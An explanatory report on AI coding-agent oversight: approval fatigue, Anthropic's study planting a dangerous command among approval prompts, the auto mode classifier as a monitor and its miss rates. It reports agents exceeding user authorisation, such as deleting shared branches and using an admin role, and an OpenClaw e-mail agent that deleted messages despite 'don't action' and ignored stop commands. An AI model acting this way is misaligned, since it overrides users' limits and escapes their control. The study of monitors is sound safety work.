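The data also covers only one company's models, and people use Claude Code almost entirely for software. A user can often check code by running it. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so Anthropic expects that people in those fields may be slower to stop approving each step.

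### Approving actions and rejecting plans

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. The company's engineering report from March, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If only one action in a hundred should be refused, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

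Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions. Part of that gap is probably because users who turn down a plan in Claude Code choose to keep planning and tell Claude what to change, so many rejections may be requests for changes. People also have more opinions about plans. In the study of 400,000 sessions, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

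A plan also gives people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that plans and previews of changed files give users the most information, while raw one-line commands give them the least. Most approval prompts in commercial products show raw one-line commands.

A command's text may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Automatic approval contributed in 80 of the reports, and some of those users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

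Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of approval prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic considers many of these rules practically the same as allowing everything, because a rule that permits any Python program also permits whatever the program does. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

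The same behavior occurs outside AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier findings that few people read or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app, and that people tend to accept consent notices that look like familiar boilerplate.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.

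The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Real users refuse 3% of all prompts, so late in a session the testers may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from ordinary ones. Some of the decline may come from differences between people, since those who click through quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. If repetition caused most of the decline, the check-in interval formula would be misleading here, because it makes checks more frequent when the catch rate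 falls, which would lower the catch rate further.

People did much better in an independent study with a different design. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

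Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language, more than a third of which were for actions nobody had requested. The testers in Anthropic's study had to spot one dangerous command among many technical ones. These differences probably explain much of the gap, though the two studies also asked people to catch different things. People don't always object to an action they didn't request. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

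Showing fewer prompts didn't improve people's decisions in Yan's study. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. When a prompt appeared for one of those actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected. However, Yan put all the late recruits in the group that wrote rules instead of assigning them at random.

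### A second model in place of the prompt

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and has since become the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. It handles each action in roughly this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require an approval prompt. It suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run anything.
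2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. The user can review the edits later.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to a second language model called the classifier.

In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block each action, leaning towards blocking. It reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged, which clears most of the false alarms. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it should block.

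The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action would help with the task. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode is meant to block this. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked Claude from using a role with full administrative control.

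When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user usually doesn't have to do anything. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing approval prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If nobody is available to answer, as in an automated run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. Users can also review a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for another try.

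Under manual approval, the agent checks in with the user on a fixed schedule, before nearly every consequential action. Auto mode replaces that schedule with a trigger, so the agent checks in only when it is repeatedly blocked or a rule requires it to ask.

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them. The classifier can't replace those questions. In the billing job, it would probably block the deletion of the old card tokens, because the agent didn't create them and nobody asked it to delete them. But it would probably let the agent spend all night rebuilding subscriptions around tokens that the new provider rejects, because each edit is harmless.

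### What the comparison leaves open

Anthropic published the tester study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The company has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, and in the same announcement it tells customers that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). A research vendor recorded the testers' answers, which is some protection against bias. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they closely resembled the examples in the classifier's rules, the test would have favoured the classifier.

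The testers also worked in an environment built for the study. A wrong click couldn't damage anything they cared about, so they may have paid less attention than an engineer working on a live customer database. But people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The study can't show which effect was stronger.

The check's 89% score in the tester study means little without its false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In the March report, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. At that rate, an agent would be wrongly blocked twenty times in about 5,000 actions, although three wrong blocks in a row could come much sooner if it kept trying similar things.

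The March report also tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so it isn't clearly different from the 11% miss rate in the tester study. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so its current error rates may be different.

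Anthropic collected those 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people caught at least some of them in time. Human judgement may add more on real work than the six extra commands in the tester study suggest.

Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. It is unclear how many users are that careful. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

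Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model rate the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions.

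There is good evidence that asking about every action is a poor safeguard in long coding sessions. The case for removing people from these decisions is weaker, because the tester study didn't include a version with only a few, well-explained prompts. In the February data from Anthropic's other customers, Claude classified 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. An agent that asked only before those would ask about once every 125 actions. People might read prompts that rare, if the agent or its harness could recognise irreversible actions beforehand.

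### The instruction that an e-mail agent lost

An instruction to check in is useless if the agent no longer has it when it should check in. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an OpenClaw agent work on a real e-mail inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue used a phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer it was working on.

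The published accounts all depend on Yue's own posts, which included screenshots of the ignored commands to stop, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. The accounts agree on the order of events but not on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly says it deleted more than 200 messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete e-mails. The reports are therefore reasonably good evidence of what Yue said happened, but the number of lost messages is uncertain.

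The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which software shortens a conversation that has become too long for the model, usually by replacing the older parts with a summary. Yue's instruction was lost during compaction. A small test run, like the one Petridis and colleagues propose, can't reveal a fault that appears only when the agent has a lot to read.

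Yan takes the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language may not be enforced. It works only if it is in the model's context and the model follows it. If the rule is in the harness instead, ordinary software can check each deletion before it happens, even if the instruction is no longer in the model's context. OpenClaw has approval prompts for commands on the user's computer, but according to its documentation, the default for a single trusted user is to run those commands without asking. The accounts of the incident don't establish which settings Yue used, or whether they covered the e-mail tool.

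Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude Code also separates permission rules, which the program enforces, from instructions to the model, which only influence what it tries to do. Auto mode's classifier also applies limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads them from the conversation before each decision, so compaction can remove them too. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

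A command to stop needs the same kind of enforcement. A stop command sent only as a message works only if the model reads and follows it, but a stop button that shuts down the program doesn't depend on the model.

Enforcing Yue's instruction with a separate prompt for each deletion could have caused approval fatigue again. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers were approving about 95% of dangerous commands, and Yue might have faced more than 200 prompts. The harness could instead have shown Yue one list of the messages the agent proposed to delete, let Yue remove any worth keeping, and blocked the deletion of anything not on the approved list. Because the harness would store the list outside the conversation, compaction couldn't erase it.
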